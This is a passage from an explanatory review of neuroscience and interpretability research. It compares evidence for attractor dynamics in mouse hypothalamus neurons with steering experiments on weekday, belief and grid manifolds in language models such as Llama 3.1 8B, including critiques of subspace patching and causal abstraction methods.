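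The microscope and laser require the mouse's head to be fixed, and a mouse in that position can't fight. But many of the same neurons are also active when a mouse watches other mice fight. In freely moving mice, about 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line were the same in both situations. So Vinograd and colleagues let head-fixed mice watch an aggressive mouse attack intruders, and fitted a dynamical system to the recordings:

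x_t = A_z x_(t−1) + b_z + noise

y_t = C x_t + d + noise

Here y_t is the activity of all the recorded neurons at time t, and x_t is a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, that summarises it. The matrix A_z and vector b_z determine how x changes from one time step to the next, and the model switches between several versions of this rule depending on x. An eigenvalue λ of A_z gives a time constant of 1/|log |λ|| time steps. At ten frames per second, an eigenvalue of 0.999 means that activity takes about 100 seconds to fade to 37% of its initial value, while 0.9 means about one second.

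In the fitted models, x₁ was slow, with time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, and x₂ was much faster. A state displaced in x₂ therefore soon returns to a line, and its position along that line, x₁, changes only slowly. Vinograd and colleagues chose which cells to stimulate using the matrix C, which shows how much each neuron contributes to x₁ and x₂. They used a model only if it explained at least 70% of the variance in held-out data.

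A good fit doesn't show that these neurons generate the slow dynamics. A slowly rising input from the senses or another brain region could produce the same recording.

### Five neurons at a time

After removing the fighting mice, Vinograd and colleagues used a laser that can target several cells at once to stimulate five of the neurons that contributed most to x₁. They did this in eight mice, with two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. Activity along x₁ rose with each pulse, decayed slowly and was still above its starting level when the next pulse came, so the effects of the pulses accumulated. This accumulation stopped after the third pulse, which suggests that the line has an end.

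In seven mice, the experimenters stimulated five neurons that contributed mainly to x₂. Activity left the line during each pulse and then returned to near where it had been. When they first moved activity along the line with x₁ pulses and then repeated the x₂ stimulation, activity returned to the new position instead of the original baseline. A population with a single resting state would also recover from a push, but always to the same place.

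Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension produced no activity along x₁ or x₂, so the accumulation was not a general response to the laser. A slow fluorescent signal can't explain the accumulation either, since the signal from x₂ neurons faded between pulses. The stimulated x₁ neurons were about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight, so the laser had not forced them to an abnormal level.

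The return from the off-manifold push is weaker evidence for an attractor than the accumulation is. The x₂ neurons would probably have gone quiet after the pulse whether or not anything was pulling the population back to the line, and stimulating them had little effect on the x₁ neurons. This result is still compatible with an attractor, because some pushes off the ring in the fly model also fade through each neuron's leak alone. A harder test would excite some x₁ neurons and silence others, leaving x₁ itself unchanged, to see whether the connections restore the usual pattern.

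### Whether the activity came from elsewhere

The activity outlasted the laser, as it did in the fly's compass. This counts strongly against the simplest version of the inherited view, in which these neurons only copy another region. To check whether each cell was just storing its own activity, Vinograd and colleagues left the stimulated neurons and every cell within 50 micrometres of them out of the analysis. The remaining x₁ neurons still accumulated the pulses. Stimulating a single x₁ neuron also raised the activity of other x₁ neurons but had little effect on x₂ neurons. In about 36% of the tested pairs of x₁ neurons, the influence was stronger than in any pair of an x₁ and an x₂ neuron.

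But the experiment can't rule out that the neurons influence one another indirectly, through another brain region. In that case, they would belong to an attractor that extends beyond the hypothalamus.

The inherited view may also be right about how the activity begins. Across the eight mice, the strength of the influence among x₁ neurons accounted for 87% of the variance in how long activity persisted along the line while the mice watched fights, but only 1% of the variance in how fast activity rose. Vinograd and colleagues suggest that outside input drives the rise. Both percentages are rough because the sample is so small.

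The line attractor is only approximate, because activity drifts back down the line over a minute or more. In the group's network model, the time constant of the whole network is

τ_n = τ_s / |1 − λ_max|

where τ_s is the time constant of the synapses and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix. If the synapses act for 0.1 seconds, a network time constant of 100 seconds requires λ_max to be within 0.001 of 1. If they act for 20 seconds, λ_max can be 0.8. The fine tuning that troubles models of the fly's compass is then much less of a problem. Vinograd and colleagues think that slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides sustain the activity, although they don't exclude a contribution from fast synapses.

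Neither kind of stimulation caused an overt change in the mouse's behaviour. The mouse was head-fixed and alone in the dark, with nothing to attack, so this is weak evidence against the line having a role in aggression. The experiment shows how activity on the line persists, but not whether moving along the line changes what the mouse does.

### Steering a language model along a curve

Researchers can't wait for a language model's activation to settle after they perturb it, but they can easily measure the effect on the output. If the model depends on position along the manifold, moving the activation along it should take the output through the concept's values in order. Moving the activation off the manifold might produce outputs that the model doesn't normally give.

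Wurgaft and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with prompts like "What day is four days after Monday?", covering all seven days and the numbers one to seven. They took the last token's activations at layer 28 of 32 and reduced them to 64 principal components. They then averaged the activations for prompts with the same correct answer, so the centroid for Friday combines prompts such as "four days after Monday" and "one day after Thursday". A periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve, passes exactly through the seven centroids.

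They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each prompt they recorded the probability of each day and the total probability of all other tokens, then averaged these over prompts with the same correct answer. They took the square root of each averaged probability so that the straight-line distance between two points equals, up to a constant factor, the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The output curve also passes through the days in calendar order, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to its neighbours.

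Distances along the two curves agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays. Straight-line distances between activations had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve.

Then they steered between every pair of days, both straight across the ring and along the curve. They replaced the activation with each of 50 points along the route and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. To measure how far these outputs departed from normal ones, they defined an energy score. For an output p and a point q on the output curve, the Bhattacharyya distance is

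D(p, q) = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

where i runs over the days and the "other" category. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The energy score adds up the distance from each of the 50 outputs to the nearest point on the curve. For weekdays it averaged 0.34 for the curved route and 0.93 for the straight one.

Suppose at one point on the straight route the model gives half the probability to Monday and half to Thursday. The nearest normal output puts nearly all of it on one of those days, so the sum is about √0.5 = 0.71 and the distance is 0.35. Fewer than three such points out of 50 would account for the entire score of 0.93. The outputs on the straight route may therefore be close to normal most of the way, with a short unnatural stretch where the answer jumps.

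Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could change only the first 32 principal components. It did not use the curve fitted to the activations, but it ended up nearer to that curve than to the straight line. To measure this, they calculated

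R² = 1 − Σ ‖h_t − c_t‖² / Σ ‖h_t − h̄‖²

where h_t is a point on the path found by the search, c_t is the nearest point on the activation curve and h̄ is the average of the path. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The measure ignores any departure in directions through which the curve itself hardly extends.

They repeated all three tests with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. In each cell, the first number is for the curve (or, in the last column, the path the search found) and the second is for the straight line.

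| Task | Correlation with output distances | Energy score | R² in the reverse test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

### What the choice of centroids guarantees

The curve did better in every comparison, but part of this advantage follows from how the experiment defines the centroids. Each centroid is the average activation for one answer. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroids for "Tuesday" and then "Wednesday", while the straight route misses both. With only four layers left, an activation typical of the answer "Tuesday" should make the model answer "Tuesday", wherever that activation lies relative to the others.

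In a simple model, the result depends little on whether the centroids form a ring. Suppose the remaining layers score each of the seven days only by the inner product of the activation with that day's centroid. The table shows the scores halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday for three arrangements of the centroids. "Bent ring" uses the similarities from the earlier derivation of the weekday circle (1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at distances of zero to three days).

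| Arrangement of the centroids | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday and Wednesday | Answer on the straight route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat circle | 0.05 | 0.20 | passes through the days in order |
| Bent ring | 0.55 | 0.45 | jumps from Monday to Thursday |
| All equidistant | 0.50 | 0 | jumps from Monday to Thursday |

A perfectly flat circle wouldn't produce the jump. Equidistant centroids would, even though they form no ring, and a curve drawn through them in calendar order would still give the days in order. Comparing the two routes is therefore a weaker test of the arrangement than it first appears.

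The correlation of 0.99 has a similar problem. Any two closed curves that pass through the same seven days in the same order, at roughly even intervals, will have nearly proportional distances along them. The lower correlation for months shows that the match is not automatic, but the match depends more on the spacing between neighbours than on the overall shape. The order of the weekday centroids is better evidence for the ring. Wurgaft and colleagues sorted them by their angle in the first two principal components, without imposing the calendar order, and this gave the calendar order.

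Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced different amounts of the prompt's activation on the two routes. They changed only the 64 principal components on the curve, but all 4,096 numbers on the straight line. This may explain some of the difference in energy, and a straight line within the 64 components would have been a fairer comparison.

The target outputs in the reverse test pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, so it is not surprising that the search finds activations near those centroids. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a penalty to keep it from drifting to unusually large activations. The need for a penalty suggests that activations far from the curve can produce the same outputs. If so, the curve is perhaps the most typical way to get natural outputs, but not the only one.

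The experiment still shows that points between two neighbouring centroids produce outputs close to the normal ones, which didn't have to be true. But the output curve is itself interpolated between seven averages, so "normal" partly means "a mixture of two neighbouring days". The results also don't show how the model worked out the answer, because at layer 28 it has nearly finished doing so. Wurgaft and colleagues say that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and that intermediate quantities remain to be tested. Steering the starting day at an early layer would be a more demanding test, since the model would still have to add the number of days.

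Another of their experiments avoids some of these problems. They assigned ordinary words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama the words from a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The model learned from the prompt which words could come next, and its activations for the words formed a curved sheet. Moving along one direction of the sheet changed one coordinate of the predicted grid position and left the other nearly unchanged. The same method also worked for a 9 × 9 cylinder, which contains loops of arbitrary words. Word statistics from training can't explain these arrangements, although the prompt contains statistics about which words are neighbours.

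They also trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. They calculated the "output" from the distances between activations and centroids, which almost guaranteed that the two curves would match. The predicted frames are more independent evidence. The car moved smoothly up the hill when they moved the activations along the curve, but it blurred and then jumped when they moved them along the straight line.

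### The two experiments control by control

| | Mouse hypothalamus | Llama 3.1 8B, weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to fit the manifold | recordings made before the stimulation | the same set of prompts used for steering |
| Size of the two perturbations | five neurons in both | 64 components on the curve, the whole activation on the line |
| Perturbation unrelated to the manifold | randomly chosen neurons | none reported |
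| Different starting points | off-manifold pushes from two positions on the line | all 42 ordered pairs of days |
| Check that the imposed state is natural | activity levels similar to those during watching | outputs compared with normal outputs |
| What the activity does afterwards | followed for 20 seconds after each pulse | not measured |
| Effect on behaviour or output | no overt change | measured at all 50 points |

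As the last two rows show, the mouse experiment provides evidence of attractor dynamics, and the Llama experiment provides evidence of an effect on the output. Neither provides evidence of both dynamics and an effect on behaviour or output, so citing them as two demonstrations of the same thing would be a mistake.

The mouse experiment was also a stronger test of the fitted model because it used different conditions from those used for fitting. Vinograd and colleagues fitted the model to neural activity recorded while the mouse watched a fight, and it predicted how the neurons would respond to laser pulses in the dark. Given the same pulses as input, the model accumulated them much as the neurons had. A comparable test for Llama would fit the curve on one kind of question and steer on another.

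The missing random control matters because the straight line leaves the curve by cutting across its interior, and an activation with 4,096 numbers can leave the curve in thousands of other directions. Random displacements of the same size would show whether the output is sensitive to leaving the curve in general. If most of them had no effect, the disruption would come from moving between the centroids of different days, and "off-manifold" would misdescribe the cause. Another useful control would be a curve through the centroids in a scrambled order. If the outputs followed the scrambled order, smooth steering would be weak evidence that the curve reflects the calendar.

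### Patches that work through an unused pathway

An intervention can also produce the expected output by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers replace only one direction of an activation, a method called subspace patching. If a and b are activations from two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

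b + [(a − b)·v] v

For the patch to change the output as intended, v must differ between the prompts and be able to affect the output. But the part of v that differs need not be the part that affects the output.

Their smallest example has three hidden units. An input x gives the hidden activity (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the network copies its input through h₃. The unit h₁ also carries x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. When the input is 1, patching in activity from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden activity to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for an input of 5 without changing h₃, because it converts the difference in h₁ into activity in h₂.

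Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. This method, from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, uses gradient descent to find directions along which replacing the model's activity changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

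They searched the residual stream after the layer they call layer 8 and the hidden units of that layer's MLP, a block that processes each token position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table gives the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they replaced | MLP | Residual stream |
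|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Replacing the MLP's activity along one direction had a large effect, but replacing all of its activity did not shift the model's output as intended. Most of the large effect depended on a component of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Such components exist because the MLP's 3,072 hidden units feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions don't affect them. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

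Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They regard these directions as real properties of distributed representations, and argue that the test for illusions would also reject valid explanations. For example, they split the direction of h₃ in the three-unit network, (0, 0, 1), into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ appears to be illusory too.

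The counterexample works only if the second part keeps its reduced length. If the second part is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the hidden activity becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h₃ passes the test. This calculation contradicts Wu and colleagues, who write that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because in a network with one output the readable part of every direction lies on the same line. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test works.

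Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. The two groups got similar results when patching in the residual stream, which changed the answer in 75% of cases for Makelov and colleagues and about 70% for Wu and colleagues.

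Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because every component's output at a token position is added to it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. The weekday experiments do this. Wurgaft and colleagues' curve is also less exposed to the problem because they fitted it to natural activations, without searching for an effect on the output. The reverse test is more exposed because it searches for such an effect.

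Makelov and colleagues also patched facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that such a patch may support only the trivial hypothesis that the model returns the answer it has been given. This could also explain the effect of moving an activation to the "Friday" centroid of the weekday curve at layer 28.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers often test a hypothesis about a model's computation by mapping parts of its activations to the variables of an algorithm, then performing interchange interventions on those parts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Most studies use a linear map between activations and variables.

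This kind of match, known as causal abstraction, doesn't require the map to be linear by definition. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that without some restriction on the map, any algorithm can match any neural network perfectly, under mild conditions. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer. Each activation then identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. It can calculate the value the algorithm's variable should have, and translate a changed value back into an activation that leads to the required output.

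In experiments, the learned maps reached nearly perfect accuracy even on networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. They also worked on inputs they weren't trained on, so testing on held-out data doesn't solve the problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends a linear map where there is reason to expect linear features. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the accuracy of a map against its complexity.

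This bears on manifolds because position along a curve is a non-linear function of the activation. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that fitting the manifold to naturally occurring activations helps to rule out empty solutions. Their argument is reasonable, since a spline through seven points is far simpler than a trained network and they did not adjust the spline to improve the steering. But they averaged the activations by correct answer, so the curve already passes through a point for each of the seven answers that steering later produces.

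A stricter test would fit the curve without some of the answers. For example, researchers could leave out Wednesday, then steer halfway from Tuesday to Thursday to see whether the arrangement of the other days is enough to make the model answer "Wednesday". The 91 ages would suit this test better than the seven days, because leaving out every third age would hardly change the curve.

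## Whether the weekday ring is continuous or seven separate states

Researchers add the arcs between the days in pictures of the weekday ring when they fit the curve. Gupta and colleagues would call the ring continuous only if some natural inputs produce activations on the arcs and those activations affect the model's later computation as values between two days would.

A ring could meet one requirement without the other. The word "late" might shift Monday's activation towards Tuesday's without affecting any later layer. Or an activation halfway along the arc between the two days might make the model give them equal probability, even though no sentence produces that activation. To test either requirement, researchers also have to decide what a point between Monday and Tuesday could represent. Time of day is the obvious candidate, and uncertainty about the day is another.

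### Time of day

Engels and colleagues found that the names of the days clustered at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether intermediate times would fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the plane defined by the day names alone. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late phrases closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the model can map intermediate times to their expected places on the circle.

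They did not compare these phrases with phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the shifts affect the model's output. They also intervened across the whole disc, but recorded only the model's top answer. With seven possible answers, the disc would divide into regions whether or not the ring was continuous, so these interventions don't settle the question either.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that gave one of 22 clock times and then a day. The first principal component of the activations at the day's token mostly tracked the hour, while the ring lay in the second and third. So the model represents the time at this token, but 99.8% of the variation among the average activations for each hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

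The remaining variation followed the pattern Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next. But the largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring represented time continuously through the week, 11 p.m. on Monday would lie about 24° from Monday's centroid and almost coincide with 1 a.m. on Tuesday. With shifts this small, the two are more than 30° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", which have nothing to do with time, moved the activations about as far as the times of day did.

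The direction of the time shifts was systematic, so the plane might still carry a little information about the hour. To test whether the model uses this information, Gupta and colleagues took unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the expected hour by adding up the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time and taking a circular average. Then they made three different changes of equal size to the activation at the day's token.

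| Change at the day's token | Change in the expected hour |
|---|---|
| Up to halfway along the ring to a neighbouring day | less than 0.02 hours |
| A random direction perpendicular to the ring | less than 0.03 hours |
| The difference between "late" and "early" phrases, without its component along the ring | 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later |

The large effect in the last row shows that the prediction depends on the activation at this token and that the changes were large enough to affect it, so neither issue explains the result in the first row. If the ring represents time, the point halfway between Wednesday and Thursday should mean midnight, yet the expected hour moved by about a minute. This is strong evidence against the time-of-day interpretation in Llama, although Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in Mistral, where the original result came from.

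### Uncertainty about the day

An activation between Monday and Tuesday might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this by recording the layer 28 activation at the full stop of each of 6,720 sentences, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The sentences covered all 21 pairs of days and ranged from certainty about one day, through an even split, to certainty about the other.

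As the split became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along the ray of one of the two days. At an even split, they were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence indicated a single day. Their angle stayed on average about 0.2 days from the nearest ray and did not move further into the gap between the rays. Once the split favoured the other day, 76 to 95% of the activations aligned with that day's ray instead.

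This fits Olah's account of a circular feature, in which an uncertain day is represented more weakly. It doesn't match movement around the ring or a simple average of the two days, which would lie midway between them in angle. On an evenly spaced ring, averaging would also reduce the distance from the centre by 10%, 38% or 78% for days one, two or three apart.

An analysis of centroids could easily have given the opposite answer. If half the activations for an uncertain sentence lie near Monday's ray and half near Thursday's, their centroid falls between the two rays, where there may be no activations. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the two groups separately.

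The result also held in five other sets of sentences, which expressed uncertainty in words, odds or percentages. However, the evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, which matter most for continuity, because their rays are so close together that the two clusters did not separate cleanly.

### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs between days might represent something other than time or uncertainty, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary text. From FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, they took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in the name of a day. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring in layer 28 and analysed the rest.

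The arcs between neighbouring days at first appeared to contain activations. The root-mean-square distance of activations from their day's centre was 0.65 times the ring's radius, and the centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were Gaussian, about a third of the activations would lie closer to another day's centre than to their own.

To find out how much of this scatter was related to the day, Gupta and colleagues made seven versions of each excerpt, identical except for the day at the end. They subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one, which removes any shift the context causes equally in all seven. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the activations formed seven distinct clusters. Under the same Gaussian assumption, fewer than 1% would now lie closer to another day.

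Movement around the ring would still be visible after this subtraction, because if a phrase moved each day towards the next, the average of the seven days would stay at the centre. But the contexts mostly shifted the seven days together and made the ring larger or smaller, without rotating it.

But the later layers receive the activations without this subtraction, and many of those activations lie between days in the plane. Gupta and colleagues interpret the shared shift as information about the context, which is reasonable because it doesn't depend on the day. They did not test whether the model uses it that way. One test would be to add the shift from one excerpt to the activation in a second and check whether the model's output still fits the second excerpt's day.

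The choice of token also makes separate clusters likely. Only seven words can appear at that position, so only the context could move the activation away from the seven usual places. The ring is hard to study at later tokens, where its radius is about a tenth as large. Words such as "midweek" and "weekend" would be worth testing because they refer to parts of the week that no single day name covers.

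### Seven minima of sensitivity

Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly the model reacts to small changes at different points on the ring and around it. They used neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the day's token in layer 2, they fitted a periodic spline σ(u) through the seven centroids, using the method of Wurgaft and colleagues. To steer a sentence about day s to another point, they replaced its activation a with

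a + μ + r(σ(u) − μ) − c_s

where c_s is the centroid of day s, μ is the centre of the ring, u is the position around the ring and r is the distance from the centre. The ring itself is at r = 1.

At each point, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a small change in each entry of this activation affects each entry of the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. The sensitivity is the Frobenius norm of this matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The resulting map had seven minima, one at each day. Because these minima extended inwards and outwards along the days' rays, Gupta and colleagues describe the representation as spokes.

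The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
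| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The seven minima in Llama's map therefore reflect a difference of only 12%, and there is almost no difference in GPT-2 XL. The difference along the ring is much larger. Steering in equal steps around the ring showed the same pattern, with the output changing little near each day and quickly on the arcs between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, so it did not arise only in the final conversion to output probabilities.

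When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 28, the output changed much more smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. But smooth output from steering at a late layer is weak evidence of continuity, because separate states would also produce it. Suppose Monday and Tuesday are the only possible answers, and steering changes the logits steadily from a lead of 4 for Monday to a lead of 4 for Tuesday. Monday's probability would then be 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% halfway, 12% at three quarters and 2% at the end.

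On the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, the early and late experiments also changed different things, the starting day and the answer respectively. Steering at the day's token gave the intended answer in about 70% of cases up to layer 14, but no longer worked by layer 22. Steering at the token where the model gives its answer had no effect until layer 18, and reached 83% by layer 31. The steps in the early experiment are therefore compatible with the smooth change in the late one.

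### How much the minima prove

The day names are separate tokens, so the steps might just reflect changes in the model's tendency to output those tokens. Gupta and colleagues chose neutral sentences partly to reduce this problem. The seven names together had only 2% of the next-token probability in these sentences, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions, but the names' logits still changed a lot during steering.

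The weekday names contribute substantially to the effect but don't fully explain it. When Gupta and colleagues removed the names from the output, the overall effect became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens also showed seven peaks. Each name's logit changed most near its own day, instead of peaking seven times around the ring. The tokens with the strongest sevenfold pattern were unrelated to weekdays, and their output directions were no more similar to those of the weekday names than random tokens' were.

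Step-like changes in output between real activations also occur with prompts unrelated to weekdays. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations in a straight line between prompts that differed only in their last token. Between dissimilar prompts, such as one ending in "was very" and one ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

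By this standard, a step between Monday and Tuesday suggests that the model treats them as distinct inputs. But Janiak and colleagues found this clear contrast in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it was weaker in larger models of the same family, so even similar inputs may have a step between them in a model as large as Llama 3.1 8B. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) also found in *Activation plateaus* that the steps sharpen with more layers between the change and the measurement, which probably explains part of the difference between layers 2 and 28.

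Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know what causes these flat regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that natural text produces. They also note that the high sensitivity between days may depend on the spline. If real intermediate states existed but followed a different curve, the spline would miss them and pass through unusual activations. The results on time of day and web text are better evidence for seven separate states, because they start from real sentences and so don't have this weakness.

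### Comparison with the fly's compass

Noorman and colleagues looked for three signs of a discrete ring in flies and did not find them in those that tracked their turns best. Only some of these signs have an equivalent in the weekday ring.

| Sign of a discrete ring in the fly | Nearest test of the weekday ring | Result in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The bump drifts to a preferred angle when the fly stops | none | – |
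| The bump stays put during slow turns | small displacements from a day | the output hardly changes |
| The bump moves unevenly during faster turns | equal steps around the ring | the output changes mostly between days |

Uneven movement is the closest parallel between the fly and Llama. The number of preferred positions would reflect the small number of computational units in the fly, whereas Llama has seven because there are seven days. If this interpretation is right, a ring of months should have 12 minima.

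The flat response near each day only partly matches the fly's possible failure to follow slow turns. The fly's compass adds up its inputs over time, so if each small turn has no effect, the entire slow turn is lost. In the language model, researchers place the activation at a position once, so two small displacements add up to a larger one, which may be enough to reach the next day.

Language models have no direct equivalent of the drift, since their activations have no time to settle. The growing contrast across layers only loosely resembles drift towards the days, because every layer has different weights and Gupta and colleagues measured the response at a different token from the one they changed.

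However, gaps in the observed activity are more informative in the language model than in the fly. A fly can move its bump past any preferred angles by turning, but none of the sentences that Gupta and colleagues tested moved the weekday activations far along the arcs. If the ring were continuous in time, the time phrases in those sentences should have moved them that far.

### A continuous quantity

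Weekdays are a difficult case for continuity because there are only seven of them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that can vary continuously, the mean of a normal distribution. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from such a distribution and rounded to whole numbers, such as "533, 460, 689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. They call the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation its belief.

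They recorded the activations at the commas between the numbers. The token is therefore the same for every mean, so differences in the activations have to come from the context. This makes the experiment better suited to looking for intermediate states than the seven day names are.

Sarfati and colleagues varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with a standard deviation of 100. They also varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200, with a mean of 500. In both cases, the activations in layer 14 lay along a smooth curve, and models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families had similar curves. But the activations for nine means, like those for seven weekdays, don't show what happens between them. Linear classifiers identified the correct mean with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last, which they could also do if the means formed nine separate clusters.

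Sarfati and colleagues ran a more relevant test on the classifiers' directions, one for each mean. They estimated the direction for 350 by, in effect, averaging those for 300 and 400, and compared the result with the direction they had trained. They report that this works without retraining, which would be surprising for unrelated categories such as cats, dogs and horses. However, seven separate states in calendar order might pass a similar test. Given the similarities in the earlier derivation of the weekday circle, the average of Monday and Wednesday has a cosine similarity of 0.74 with Tuesday. The test therefore supports an ordered arrangement more than a continuous one.

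### Beliefs that change partway through a list

Sarfati and colleagues also gave the model lists in which the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. This is better evidence that the model occupies intermediate states, because it had to move from one estimate to another in response to ordinary input. The mean of its output moved quickly to 700, but the standard deviation rose above 100 and took about 300 tokens to fall back.

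The model was not simply averaging all the numbers so far. An ideal observer who assumed that the distribution never changed would expect a standard deviation of about

√(100² + 400² · n₁n₂/t²)

where n₁ and n₂ are how many numbers came before and after the change, and t is their total. After 1,000 new numbers, this observer would expect a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Llama had reached 700 long before then.

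During the change, the activations passed through states with a larger standard deviation instead of following the curve for means between 300 and 700 at a standard deviation of 100. The model therefore distinguishes uncertainty about the mean from confidence that it is 500. Similarly, the uncertain weekday sentences moved the activations towards the centre of the ring rather than to a day in between.

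These transitional states suggest that the two fitted curves are only part of a continuous surface of means and standard deviations. However, the path that Sarfati and colleagues compared with the ideal observer is an average over ten lists. If the model's estimate jumped at a different moment in each list, the average would still look gradual. Paths for individual lists would be stronger evidence.

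### Steering between beliefs

Sarfati and colleagues tested whether intermediate states have the expected effect by steering activations from a mean of 300 towards 500. Moving halfway along the straight line to the centroid for 700 produced outputs with a mean of 500 but a standard deviation well above 100. Moving along a spline through the centroids changed the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100.

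As with the weekday curve, the spline passes through the target's centroid, so the outputs along the way are better evidence than the output at the target. Those outputs also stayed close to the intended distributions. But Sarfati and colleagues steered last-layer activations, so their smooth outputs have the same weakness as the weekday results from layer 28.

Interpolation can miss real intermediate states. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activations for other combinations of mean and standard deviation by starting at (500, 100) and adding the shifts from the two curves. The predictions did not match the activations that lists with those properties produced. The intermediate states certainly exist, so the interpolation method was at fault. A spline through seven weekdays could fail in the same way.

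The belief manifold would also make a good control for the weekday sensitivity map. Researchers could fit a curve through the nine means at an early layer and measure sensitivity along it. If sensitivity were lowest exactly at the fitted means, and the minima moved when researchers fitted the curve to different means, the seven weekday minima would be weak evidence of separate states. If sensitivity stayed level along the curve, the weekday minima would be much harder to explain as a product of the fitting method.

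## Whether a model computes with the geometry it displays

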